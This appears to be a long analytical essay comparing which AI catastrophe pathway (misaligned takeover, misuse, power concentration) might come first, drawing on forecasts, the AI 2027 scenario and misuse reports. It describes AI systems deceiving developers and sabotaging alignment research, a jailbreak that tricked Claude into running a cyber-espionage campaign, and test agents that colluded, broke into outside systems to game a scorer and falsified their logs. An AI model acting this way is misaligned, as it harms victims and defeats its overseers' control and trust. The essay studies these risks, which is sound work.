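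Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three extreme outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They think an argument for extinction must explain why people everywhere would fail to survive or adapt, given how widely scattered they are. They also think a catastrophe need not be existential if people survive with enough capacity to rebuild and can still regain control of their future.

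Whether an event is terminal does not depend on how bad it is. A collapse that left a few million farmers with no prospect of ever making computer chips again would be terminal, because they could never build a misaligned AI. A world government that permanently banned advanced AI and enforced the ban would also be terminal, even if life under it was tolerable. A misaligned AI that took control but spared some people would be terminal for the other pathways, because the survivors could not use AI to seize power from it.

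Risks are semi-competing when some of the events are not terminal. *Fitting a shared frailty illness-death model to left-truncated semi-competing risks data* gives the example of dementia, which can occur before death but not after it. The study describes a person's possible histories with three hazards: dementia, death without dementia, and death after developing dementia.

The same diagram works for AI, with three boxes labelled "undisturbed", "damaged" and "ended". Every history starts in the undisturbed box. One arrow runs from undisturbed to damaged, for disasters such as a pandemic or a coup that leave AI development possible. A second arrow runs from undisturbed to ended, and a third from damaged to ended. No arrow leaves the ended box. Unlike the dementia model, this one probably needs a fourth arrow from damaged back to undisturbed, because societies can recover from pandemics and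 overthrow dictators.

Suppose that, in the ten-year window with p at 0.9, catastrophes from the other pathways still happen at a rate of 2% a year, but only one in ten is terminal and the rest don't affect later risks. The other pathways then end only 2.0% of histories during the window, instead of 18.1%. Misalignment ends 88.2%, and the other pathways end another 4.9% afterwards. In about 16% of histories, though, the first catastrophe is non-terminal, and in nearly nine tenths of those a misaligned superintelligence later kills everyone.

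The assumption that nothing else changes is only there to simplify the arithmetic. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) uses Ord's term "existential risk factor" for a situation or event that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without necessarily being one. McAleese gives the example of a war between great powers, which he thinks is unlikely to end humanity directly but could destroy the cooperation needed to build AI carefully. In the diagram, such a war would make the arrow from "damaged" to "ended" stronger than the arrow from "undisturbed" to "ended". A disaster that wrecked the chip industry might weaken the arrow from "damaged" to "ended" for a while.

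The diagram also doesn't need the potential survival times in Tsiatis's proof, which nobody can fully observe. *The versatility of multi-state models for the analysis of longitudinal data* recommends working with movements between states partly for this reason. For the diagram, a forecaster only has to estimate how likely each arrow is in a world that has reached the box where it starts. They still have to estimate the net risk of misuse separately.

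Whether an event counts as terminal can depend on the purpose of the study. Cancer researchers often treat a relapse as terminal, according to *Competing risks data in clinical oncology*, because it means that the treatment under study has failed, even though the patient may respond to another treatment. Someone studying how humanity is most likely to lose its future might likewise treat a lasting tyranny as terminal, but someone studying whether misaligned AI will kill everyone should keep tracking events after the tyranny begins.

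### The choice of endpoint

The pathways' shares also depend on which outcome counts as the catastrophe. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people estimated several large risks. They included experts and "superforecasters", who had strong records on short-term questions. Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives the superforecasters' median estimates for 2100. One column below shows the chance that the cause kills more than 10% of humanity (about 800 million people at the 2022 population) within five years. The other shows the chance that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, which the tournament counted as extinction.

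| Cause | More than 10% die | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |

In these forecasts, nuclear weapons are almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI is about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing the extinction figures by the catastrophe figures suggests that roughly one in six AI catastrophes would cause extinction, compared with one in eighty for engineered pathogens. These ratios are rough because the figures are medians across forecasters, and the pathogen questions came from a separate survey after the tournament. The AI figures do not separate misalignment from misuse. But if AI misuse mostly works through weapons such as pathogens, its share of the risk would be smaller for extinction than for catastrophe.

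People also disagree about how likely a misaligned takeover is to cause extinction. MIRI expects everyone to die. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts the chance of extinction at about 25% and the expected death toll at about half of all living people. It argues that an AI expanding across space could keep humans alive using less than a billionth of the resources it would eventually control, so it might do so even if it cared about them only slightly. One commenter accepted the form of the argument but put the chance that an AI would care even slightly at no more than 10–15%.

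*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) shows a similar gap. It estimates AI risk by comparing AI with cases such as human intelligence and corporations. On average, these comparisons imply a chance of about 0.03% to 4% that AGI causes human extinction by 2070, but a 16% to 26% chance that it controls the resources humans now control. An AI in control of those resources would leave little for a human tyrant to seize, so it could preempt power concentration without killing everyone.

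In 1,000 histories from the window model, with a ten-year window and p at 0.9, misaligned AI takes over in 737 and the other pathways end 222. Until now "fatal" has covered all 737 takeovers, but suppose that only one in four causes extinction, as Redwood Research estimates. Suppose also that one in ten of the other pathways' 222 terminal events causes extinction, since many of them are permanent tyrannies or collapses. For the threshold of a billion deaths, suppose that half of those 222 events kill that many people, and that in 100 of the 737 takeover histories an engineered pandemic had already done so before the takeover. In the remaining 637, suppose that the takeover kills a billion people three times out of four.

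| Endpoint | Misalignment | Other pathways | Other pathways' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 184 | 22 | 11% |
| Existential catastrophe | 737 | 222 | 23% |
| First event to kill a billion people | 478 | 211 | 31% |

The same histories therefore give the other pathways between a ninth and almost a third of the total. The preemption claim may be true for extinction but false for a billion deaths. The third row also attributes to misuse 100 disasters that preempted nothing, because misaligned AI still took over afterwards.

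Power concentration is the hardest pathway to classify. If a dictator takes over the world, rules for ten years and then builds an AI that kills everyone, the extinction is a misalignment catastrophe. But if we are counting existential catastrophes, the classification depends on whether humanity could still have recovered during those ten years. If there was no realistic way left to remove the dictator, the existential catastrophe happened before the AI was built and counts as power concentration.

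### The argument in reverse

A forum post titled *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* uses the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that progress towards AGI is gradual, so people will have very capable systems that fall just short of it ("AGI-1"), and some people will use them for harm. Its example is the company behind DALL-E, which blocked its image generator from producing pornography and pictures of famous people. When Stable Diffusion gave the public a similar tool without those limits, people quickly made both kinds of images.

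The post was a response to the Future Fund, a grant-making organisation. The fund had put at 15% the chance that, if AGI is developed by 2070, humanity will go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential because it loses control of AGI. According to the post, this figure makes sense only on the further condition that humanity survives the deliberate use of AGI-1 for harm. The author considers surviving that stage the dominant factor and the one more worth investing in. In symbols, with M for a misalignment catastrophe and V for surviving earlier misuse:

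P(M) = P(V) × P(M | V)

This is the same as S × p in the window model. The formula is correct, but it doesn't show that the Future Fund made a mistake. If misuse ended humanity before AGI, nobody would develop AGI. That possibility lowers the chance that AGI arrives, but a probability conditional on AGI already excludes it. Misuse that ended humanity would lower the fund's conditional figure only if it happened after AGI arrived but before humans lost control.

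Taking such things into account, the author also estimates that the unconditional risk from misalignment is "well below 5%". Earlier misuse alone would lower the risk from 15% to 5% only if it had a two-in-three chance of ending humanity first, which would take about 55 years at 2% a year. The estimate also reflects the possibilities that solving the misuse problem might make alignment easier and that difficulties with misuse might slow AI research, as bans and moratoriums slowed work on nuclear and biological weapons.

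One commenter agreed that people would abuse AI that falls short of superintelligence, but argued that this would prevent a later misalignment catastrophe only if the abuse were itself an existential catastrophe, which the commenter doubted. This objection rules out most of the post's examples, since a revenge attack or a manipulated election does not stop anyone from building AGI. Strictly, though, the condition should be that the misuse prevents a later misalignment catastrophe, not that it is existential. A lasting tyranny might not prevent one, while a smaller disaster would if it frightened governments into a permanent worldwide ban on AGI.

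The author answered with a harder case, in which somebody instructs each new AI release to "become superintelligent and then destroy humanity". A system told to do this would surely become dangerous at least a little before one given innocent instructions. The commenter accepted that this could happen, but thought it would happen so soon before AI becomes dangerous by itself that preventing it would leave little extra time to solve alignment. By then neither disputed that such an attack could be terminal, but they disagreed about how much time would separate it from AI becoming dangerous by itself.

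## Forecasts and scenarios of which pathway comes first

Forecasters rarely estimate the length of the window directly. They predict when AI will reach particular milestones, and readers have to infer the window's length from those dates.

### Dates for general AI

The most detailed dates come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In August the group wrote that its forecasts had moved slightly earlier again.

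The simplest of its methods extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI now doubles their speed, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an uplift of 20 would amount to an Automated Coder. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The starting figure is very uncertain. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04 would delay the milestone until spring 2030, while an uplift of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's own staff, would bring it forward to autumn 2027.

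Two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on the length of the tasks AI can complete, gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They concede that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views.

The August forecasts also deliberately assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it down. A law that delayed superintelligence by five years would lengthen the window.

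Other forecasters give later dates for other milestones. On 26 July 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system, which must also be able to direct a robot that assembles a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey in April and May 2026, gives a median year for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

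| Forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 |

The institute asked the experts how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year they would agree if they did. The median answer to the first question was 80%, so the experts' date of 2050 leaves out a one-in-five chance that no such agreement comes this century. The definition is also demanding, because AGI has to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Even after such a system exists, experts might take years to agree that it qualifies.

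Small changes in a question's wording can move these dates by decades. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, reviewed five groups of forecasters in *Shrinking AGI timelines*. It found that all five had moved their estimates earlier in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable.

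### From general AI to takeover

None of these milestones is a takeover. An AI that can replace a company's programmers may be poor at running a war or a power station. The AI Futures Project therefore forecasts two later stages. The first is AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The second is superintelligence, which it defines as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. Takeoff speed, the rate at which AI moves through these stages, determines how much of the window is left once AI can automate its own research.

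Takeoff is fast if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose automated researchers take six months to double the speed of AI research, and each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The first three doublings then take 6, 4.2 and 2.9 months, and an endless series would take 20 months in total, since 6/(1 − 0.7) = 20. In practice some physical limit would stop the doublings earlier. If each doubling instead takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, the tenth alone takes more than two and a half years.

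The group's first takeoff model, from April 2025, used a ratio of about 0.7. In its December 2025 model, the median ratio was 1.2, counting only improvements in the AIs' judgement about which experiments to run. The doublings still sped up in 38% of that model's simulations. Growth in computing power would add to the pace whether or not the doublings sped up. The August 2026 update again lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs, because it accounts for the time a company needs to train a new model before it benefits from better software.

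Lifland's own estimates, which also account for factors the model omits, were a 30% chance that superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within one year and a 60% chance that it follows within three. In episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety research, he put the median gap at two years and the 80th percentile at about ten.

Subtracting one median date from another does not give this gap. On the podcast, before the April update, Lifland's medians were 2032 for the Automated Coder and 2036 for superintelligence, which are four years apart, but he expects a gap of only two years. Both forecasts have long tails of very late dates, which push the superintelligence median even later.

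Slow cases also add more to the danger from other pathways than the median suggests. Lifland's figures roughly fit a window of six months (30% probability), two years (30%), six years (20%) or fifteen years (20%). With the window model's 2% yearly hazard, this gives an 8.9% chance that another pathway strikes first, compared with 3.9% if the window is certain to last two years. The fifteen-year cases account for more than half of the 8.9%. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster on the August update, would give long windows less probability because he thinks automated chip design and production would make it quite unlikely that AI takes more than five years to get from automated coding to expert level.

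These calculations measure the window from the arrival of the Automated Coder, but it may open earlier, because an AI probably needs less ability to explain how to grow a virus than to replace every programmer at an AI company. If the window opens in 2026, it also includes the years before general AI arrives. It would then last under three years with Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date and a one-year takeoff, or ten years with Lifland's 2036 date. If AGI comes only in 2050, as the expert panel expects, the window lasts more than twenty years, and the window model gives the other pathways at least a one-in-three chance of coming first.

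So the preemption claim depends on general AI arriving early and takeoff being fast. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, these tend to occur together because the same assumptions speed up progress before and after the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right. He suspects that if general AI arrives late, companies will have accumulated so much computing power by then that takeoff will be extremely fast.

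### The dispute over a three-year window

MIRI's *The Problem* originally claimed that once AI can do a task at all, it vastly outstrips humans almost immediately. A reader of a copy posted on a forum objected that this was false of chess, essay writing and programming. A defender of the text agreed that the wording was hyperbolic and offered a milder version, in which humans usually fall behind within a handful of years of AI becoming competitive with professionals. The defender asked whether the main point would still hold with that change.

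A critic replied that the milder version "substantially complicates" the case for expecting a takeover. If AIs roughly as good as humans exist for several years first, superintelligence will arrive in a world very different from today's. Everyone will have seen how important AI is. Researchers can study how the weaker AIs go wrong, restrict them so that they can't do much damage, and use them for alignment research. When asked whether a three-year window would change the conclusion, the critic said that it makes takeover much harder to analyse and, after that analysis, about three times less likely. The critic still put the overall chance of takeover at around 35%.

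One reply from people on MIRI's side was that the practical advice stays the same, because AI companies would probably waste the time. Another was that people who hope to use the window are too confident about what it will look like, and that their various hopes would tend to fail together.

The longest reply compared AI to a dragon that somebody is raising in a city. The owner can learn a lot while the dragon is small. But one day it will be strong enough to burn the city down, and everything the owner has learned has to work the first time it is tested on a dragon that size. This is true even if the dragon takes ten years to grow instead of a day.

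The critic accepted that nobody can avoid all risk at that step, but pointed out that the dragon's owner was supposed to fail, not just risk failing. People often rely on a machine in conditions where they have never tested it, and one built in America usually works in Australia.

The critic thinks the key question is whether AIs start to plot against people at about the same level of ability at which they could win. If plotting starts much earlier, researchers can catch weak plotters and test remedies on them. If it starts much later, researchers will have very capable AIs to help them work on the problem. The defender replies that many things change at once when AI becomes strong enough to take over, so even if researchers observed half of the changes in advance and guessed half of the rest, the remainder could still be fatal.

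A longer window wouldn't by itself settle this factual disagreement. The defenders of *The Problem* have good reason to say that slow progress is not enough for safety, but they haven't shown that it makes little difference. Their remark that slow progress would not change the advice is irrelevant to estimating which catastrophe comes first.

The dispute was about misalignment, but its answer also affects the other pathways. Over three years at 2% a year, those pathways have about a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe before superintelligence arrives. If the critic is right, the same three years also make superintelligence less likely to be fatal, which has a much larger effect. In the window model, cutting the chance that superintelligence is fatal from 90% to 30% raises the other pathways' share of the total risk from 11% to 58%.

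### The two endings of AI 2027

Some writers have tried to work out the order of events by writing detailed scenarios. The AI Futures Project published the best-known example, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. It starts in mid-2025 and splits into two endings in late 2027. Lifland described both endings on the AXRP podcast.

In the story, AI speeds up AI research by about half in early 2026. By early 2027, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has nearly automated its programming. China steals the company's model, which tightens the race between the two countries. Over the rest of the year, AIs improve their own successors until they far exceed humans.

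The models also become steadily less trustworthy. The early ones flatter their users because training rewards answers that sound good. Later ones pick up goals that OpenBrain didn't intend, and one called Agent-4 deliberately deceives the company. Staff find signs that it has been sabotaging alignment research. Somebody leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*, and a committee of government and company officials votes on whether to slow down.

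If the committee votes to keep racing, events take this course:

- Agent-4 stays inside OpenBrain and designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company.
- OpenBrain and then the government hand more and more decisions to the AI, because it makes them better than people do.
- In 2028 and 2029 robots build factories that build more robots, in special zones where the AI does as it likes.
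- The United States and China agree to run a shared AI on new chips. Both countries' AIs are misaligned, so the shared one is too.
- In 2030 the AI no longer needs people, and it kills almost all of them with a bioweapon.

Unlike the misaligned AIs in many older stories, Agent-4 doesn't try to escape. Lifland's reason is that the leading companies own most of the chips, so an escaped AI would fall behind its rivals. It might also get caught, whereas an AI that stays can end up advising the most powerful people in the world.

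In the story, superintelligence arrives by December 2027, but extinction comes only in 2030. Lifland said the AI delays because it loses little by waiting and wants to be sure it can survive without humans. He also said the team hadn't thought much about the exact timing. He thinks people can no longer take back control after the end of 2027.

Which of these dates is the cutoff for another catastrophe to come first depends on the pathway. A politician who tried to seize power with OpenBrain's AI in 2028 would fail, because by then the AI is pursuing its own goals. A terrorist with an older AI might still release a virus in 2028 or 2029, and if the virus killed everyone, misaligned AI would not have caused the extinction. OpenBrain's AI would have a strong motive to stop the terrorist, though, because it needs people alive until its factories can run without them.

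If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI. Its lead over China is only a few months, too short to be sure the new approach will work, but it does. The countries again agree on a shared AI, and this time the American one is aligned and the Chinese one isn't. The world survives, but a small group of officials and executives controls the most powerful technology ever built. Lifland conceded that this ending "maybe doesn't end great either", because that group might keep its power.

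In this second ending, power concentration could become permanent at about the same date as the takeover in the first, with no misaligned AI to prevent it. The two endings have almost the same timetable up to the vote. They differ because only the people in the second ending get alignment right, with a good deal of luck.

The preemption claim depends on an easily overlooked fact about the story, which is that no terrorist, cult or hostile government causes a terminal catastrophe before the vote in either ending. The story has a different subject and does not argue that such a catastrophe is impossible.

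The story has so far been more accurate about technology than about politics. In its August update, the AI Futures Project judged that real progress had run at about 70–90% of the story's pace, and that a steady 75% would produce an Automated Coder in mid-2027. But the story also had China combining its AI companies into a national project by mid-2026, and the group saw no sign that this had happened. The story's accuracy about politics is more relevant to comparing pathways, because misuse and power concentration depend on what governments and individuals decide to do.

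### What each catastrophe requires

Another approach is to ask what abilities an AI would need before each catastrophe became possible. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, reviewed several ways AI could go very badly in a July 2026 essay for Windows on Theory. He set the essay in 2030 but wrote that it could equally be 2035 or 2040. He didn't put the disasters in order, but his descriptions suggest a rough order because the disasters require very different abilities.

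Cyberattacks require the least from AI, because criminals and governments already carry them out and AI only has to make them cheaper or better. Barak expects AI to help defenders more in the long run, since it could fix bugs and monitor networks at hospitals and town halls that can't afford security staff. But attackers may adopt it sooner, so on his account the danger is greatest early on. A cyberattack that ended humanity, or even civilisation, is much harder to imagine than one that caused enormous damage.

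An AI-assisted biological attack requires an AI that gives good advice and a person willing to follow it. The AI needs no plans of its own and can be far from superintelligent. Most weapons of mass destruction also require materials that are hard to get, but Barak thinks knowledge may be a larger part of the obstacle for biological weapons. Because freely downloadable models keep improving, he concludes that companies cannot block this advice forever. Refusals only provide time to put in place better vaccines, early detection of outbreaks and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Of the dangers in his essay, this is the strongest candidate for a terminal one that comes before superintelligence, although he does not say that such an attack would kill everyone.

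An elected government could also become a dictatorship using fairly ordinary AI. Barak's example is a government that uses a data centre full of AI tax inspectors against its opponents. The AI inspectors would not resign or tell the press, as human officials might. They would need to read documents and follow orders reliably, which takes much less capability than defeating an army. Legislatures and courts also adopt AI more slowly than governments do, so they may be unable to stop the government in time.

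Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups considers faster seizures of power by very small groups, and most of these need stronger AI. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AIs that are loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into military robots, and the robots would pass every safety test and later carry out a coup. Or a few insiders could keep sole access to an AI that is better than any human at designing weapons, planning and hacking.

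The insiders' coup would come very late in the window. It requires an AI far ahead of everyone in weapons and strategy, and such an AI could probably overpower humanity if it were misaligned, so a coup and a takeover would become possible at the same time. The plotters would also need the AI to obey them, so the control argument for preemption applies in full. A coup by secretly loyal robots might not need superintelligence, but the army would first have to buy a great many of them. The gradual slide into dictatorship that Barak describes avoids both problems and could begin years earlier.

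A fast takeoff would bring the insiders' coup and the takeover closer still. Lifland described a possible "lock-in moment" at which some company or government could take over the world. In a fast takeoff, this might happen before anyone else had a comparable AI. He thinks such a concentration of power would be less likely if several companies were about equally advanced, because they could check one another, although a government might still help a favoured company crush the rest.

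Barak wrote that current models misunderstand instructions, cheat and cut corners, but don't generally pretend to do a task while secretly pursuing an unrelated aim of their own, an ability that misaligned takeover needs. As long as this holds, one AI can watch another without much risk that they will conspire. He finds *AI 2027* much more realistic than the sudden escape of Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and doesn't rule it out, but he expects warning signs first. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably reply that an AI good enough at plotting would hide those signs.

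By this estimate, misuse disasters and gradual dictatorship become possible first, while insider coups and takeovers by misaligned AI become possible later and close together. But a catastrophe that becomes possible early may still happen late or not at all. For example, people have been able to make some biological weapons for decades but have rarely used them.

Barak guesses that if AI goes very badly, no single pathway will be responsible. He calls this outcome a "hot mess" and compares it to the start of the First World War. In his sketch, job losses turn the public against AI, and a serious but not catastrophic AI-assisted terrorist attack leads the US government to keep the best models for itself. Misaligned models inside the companies then do things that nobody authorised. China begins a secret project of its own, and one country attacks while it thinks it is ahead. Misuse, misalignment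 and power concentration all contribute to this war, so any rule that attributed it to whichever came first would be arbitrary.

### Why a scenario has no probability to offer

A good scenario can show that an order of events is possible by filling in the steps that a general argument leaves out. A reader who doubted that an AI could take control without escaping from its company can look at Agent-4 and say which step seems wrong. Writing the steps down can also expose problems. Lifland's team tried for some time to write an ending in which the world slowed down long enough to be confident of alignment, but could not make the politics believable. This suggests that such a slowdown would be hard to achieve, or at least that these writers find it hard to imagine.

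Readers can be misled if they treat the order of events in a scenario as the likely order. A story with ten steps, each 70% likely given the steps before it, has less than a 3% chance of coming true. Lifland guessed that the particular goals his team gave the AI in its scenario were only 10–20% likely. The probability that misalignment comes first is the sum of the probabilities of every scenario in which it does, including those nobody has written.

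Stories also tend to leave out rare events. Lifland gave the example of something very strange that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses what is most likely to happen in the next month will never include it, but it has about a 67% chance of happening at least once in three years. He thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few such surprises.

This matters for the preemption claim because a terminal act of misuse is this kind of event. At 2% a year, it has almost a 10% chance of happening within five years, but a writer who picks the most likely event for each month will never include it. Misaligned takeover grows out of trends that run through the whole scenario, so the same method can easily include it. Scenarios can therefore show misalignment coming first every time, even if their writers believe misuse has a real chance of coming first.

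The scenario has one leading company because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the team began writing in early 2024. By publication the race looked closer, but changing this would have meant rewriting everything that followed. The assumption affects how the pathways compare, because the likelihood of a coup depends on the number of leading companies. Of the scenario's two endings, the team thought the race ending more likely. It added the other partly to show what success might look like and partly so that readers wouldn't think the team was certain of doom.

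The AI Futures Project gets its probabilities for automated coding from a model rather than from the story. It runs the model many times with different inputs and counts how often each result occurs. Lifland has considered a similar simulation for alignment that would track an AI's goals, the tests its developers run and how they respond to the results. He told AXRP that it wouldn't be much use without a good way to estimate the chance of misalignment at each step, which he doesn't have.

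## What misuse and loss of control have looked like so far

Criminals and spies have used AI against hundreds of organisations, and in July 2026 AI agents broke into an outside company that nobody had told them to attack. Misuse has done more harm so far, but the most alarming change during 2026 was in loss of control, where AI acts outside the limits its developers set. Real events provide much less evidence about power concentration. None of these events came close to ending humanity, and they are a poor guide to which pathway would do so first.

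### Beginners in a virus laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of whether AI chatbots help beginners with the laboratory work of making a virus. The virus was harmless. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, the use of a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and participants had to pick their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

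The main measure was how many people completed all three of the following tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a gap that chance could plausibly explain. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. After the trial, the researchers pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

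This is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The models tested are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do.

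The trial tested much less than a terminal event would require. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. An attacker would need to do all of that with a pathogen capable of killing everyone, and then spread it. But the most dangerous attackers may be trained biologists, and the trial didn't measure how much AI helps them.

### Scientists who hid where they were

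Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives some evidence about experts. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in which people used its Claude models for work that could support biological weapons. In one, an online platform gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic's filters blocked a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. The company banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days and later changed the platform to use more permissive models for requests Claude would refuse.

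In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu. The research was at a very early stage. The filters confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that these models gave mostly clerical help.

Anthropic says the people in the five cases are working scientists and does not claim that any of them intended harm. The same research could help with vaccines. Still, the cases show that experts want AI's help with dangerous biology and that one company's refusals don't stop them for long. A terminal event would still require someone to finish such work, produce a pathogen far worse than any known one and release it, by accident or on purpose.

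### The developers' own thresholds

AI companies also test their models for dangerous capabilities and commit to stronger safeguards once a model crosses a set threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it activated protections to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and called this a precaution. Anthropic says in its misuse report that its 2025 models were clearly well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, and that it can't give the same assurance about its current models.

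Anthropic released its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. Expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biological problems, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. But no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what result would have led to a different decision.

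Anthropic also judged that the model had not reached its second cyber threshold, which requires an AI that can run whole cyber operations by itself and keep inventing new ways to attack. The model is still very good at parts of this work. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), it rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws in one of Anthropic's tests. Defenders can use this ability too, and Mozilla has used Claude models to find and fix flaws in Firefox.

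A threshold for AI research is relevant to the length of the window. Mowshowitz reports that, the day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met this threshold. The company based this on the progress it expects from future models. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, had estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9. That is just under the threshold of 2, and METR's range of uncertainty extended above 2.

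The date when a model crosses a threshold depends partly on where the company sets the threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) revised the definitions for both novel weapons and AI research. Crossing every threshold would only mean that a model was more capable of helping with a catastrophe; somebody would still have to use it for one, or the model would have to pursue one itself.

### Spies and thieves

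Evidence of people using AI to do harm is much stronger in cyberspace. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. According to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the attackers fooled Claude into believing that it was working for a cybersecurity firm on defensive tests. Claude then carried out 80–90% of the operation by itself. The targets were about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

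By September 2026, Anthropic had seen every kind of attacker it investigated work this way, from state intelligence services to lone individuals. It linked one group to Russian espionage against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Extortionists stole over a terabyte of data from a technology provider, and others took data belonging to about 200 customers of a software company. AI agents did nearly all the work in these thefts, but people still chose the targets and looked through the stolen data.

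These attacks had real victims, which makes misuse the most damaging pathway so far. But the attackers were stealing money or secrets, which are worth having only while banks and governments still function. Only someone with different motives would turn the same tools against civilisation as a whole, and it isn't clear that a cyberattack could end it.

Anthropic's report also doesn't show how common such attacks are. It covers only the most notable cases Anthropic had found among its own users, and Anthropic can't see what people do with models they have downloaded from someone else.

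### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known loss of control happened in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well several of its models could attack software. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards for the test. Some of the agents running on those models went outside the test and broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

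OpenAI let outside investigators examine what had happened. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. This was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI for the analysis and warn that it was often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted.

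OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most had been given impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat. They quickly found a way to produce the right answers, but their reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the break-in gained them nothing.

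The agents were not trying to do damage for its own sake. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own investigation as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and probably unauthorised, and they continued. Some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the other agents. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified small parts of the record of their actions.

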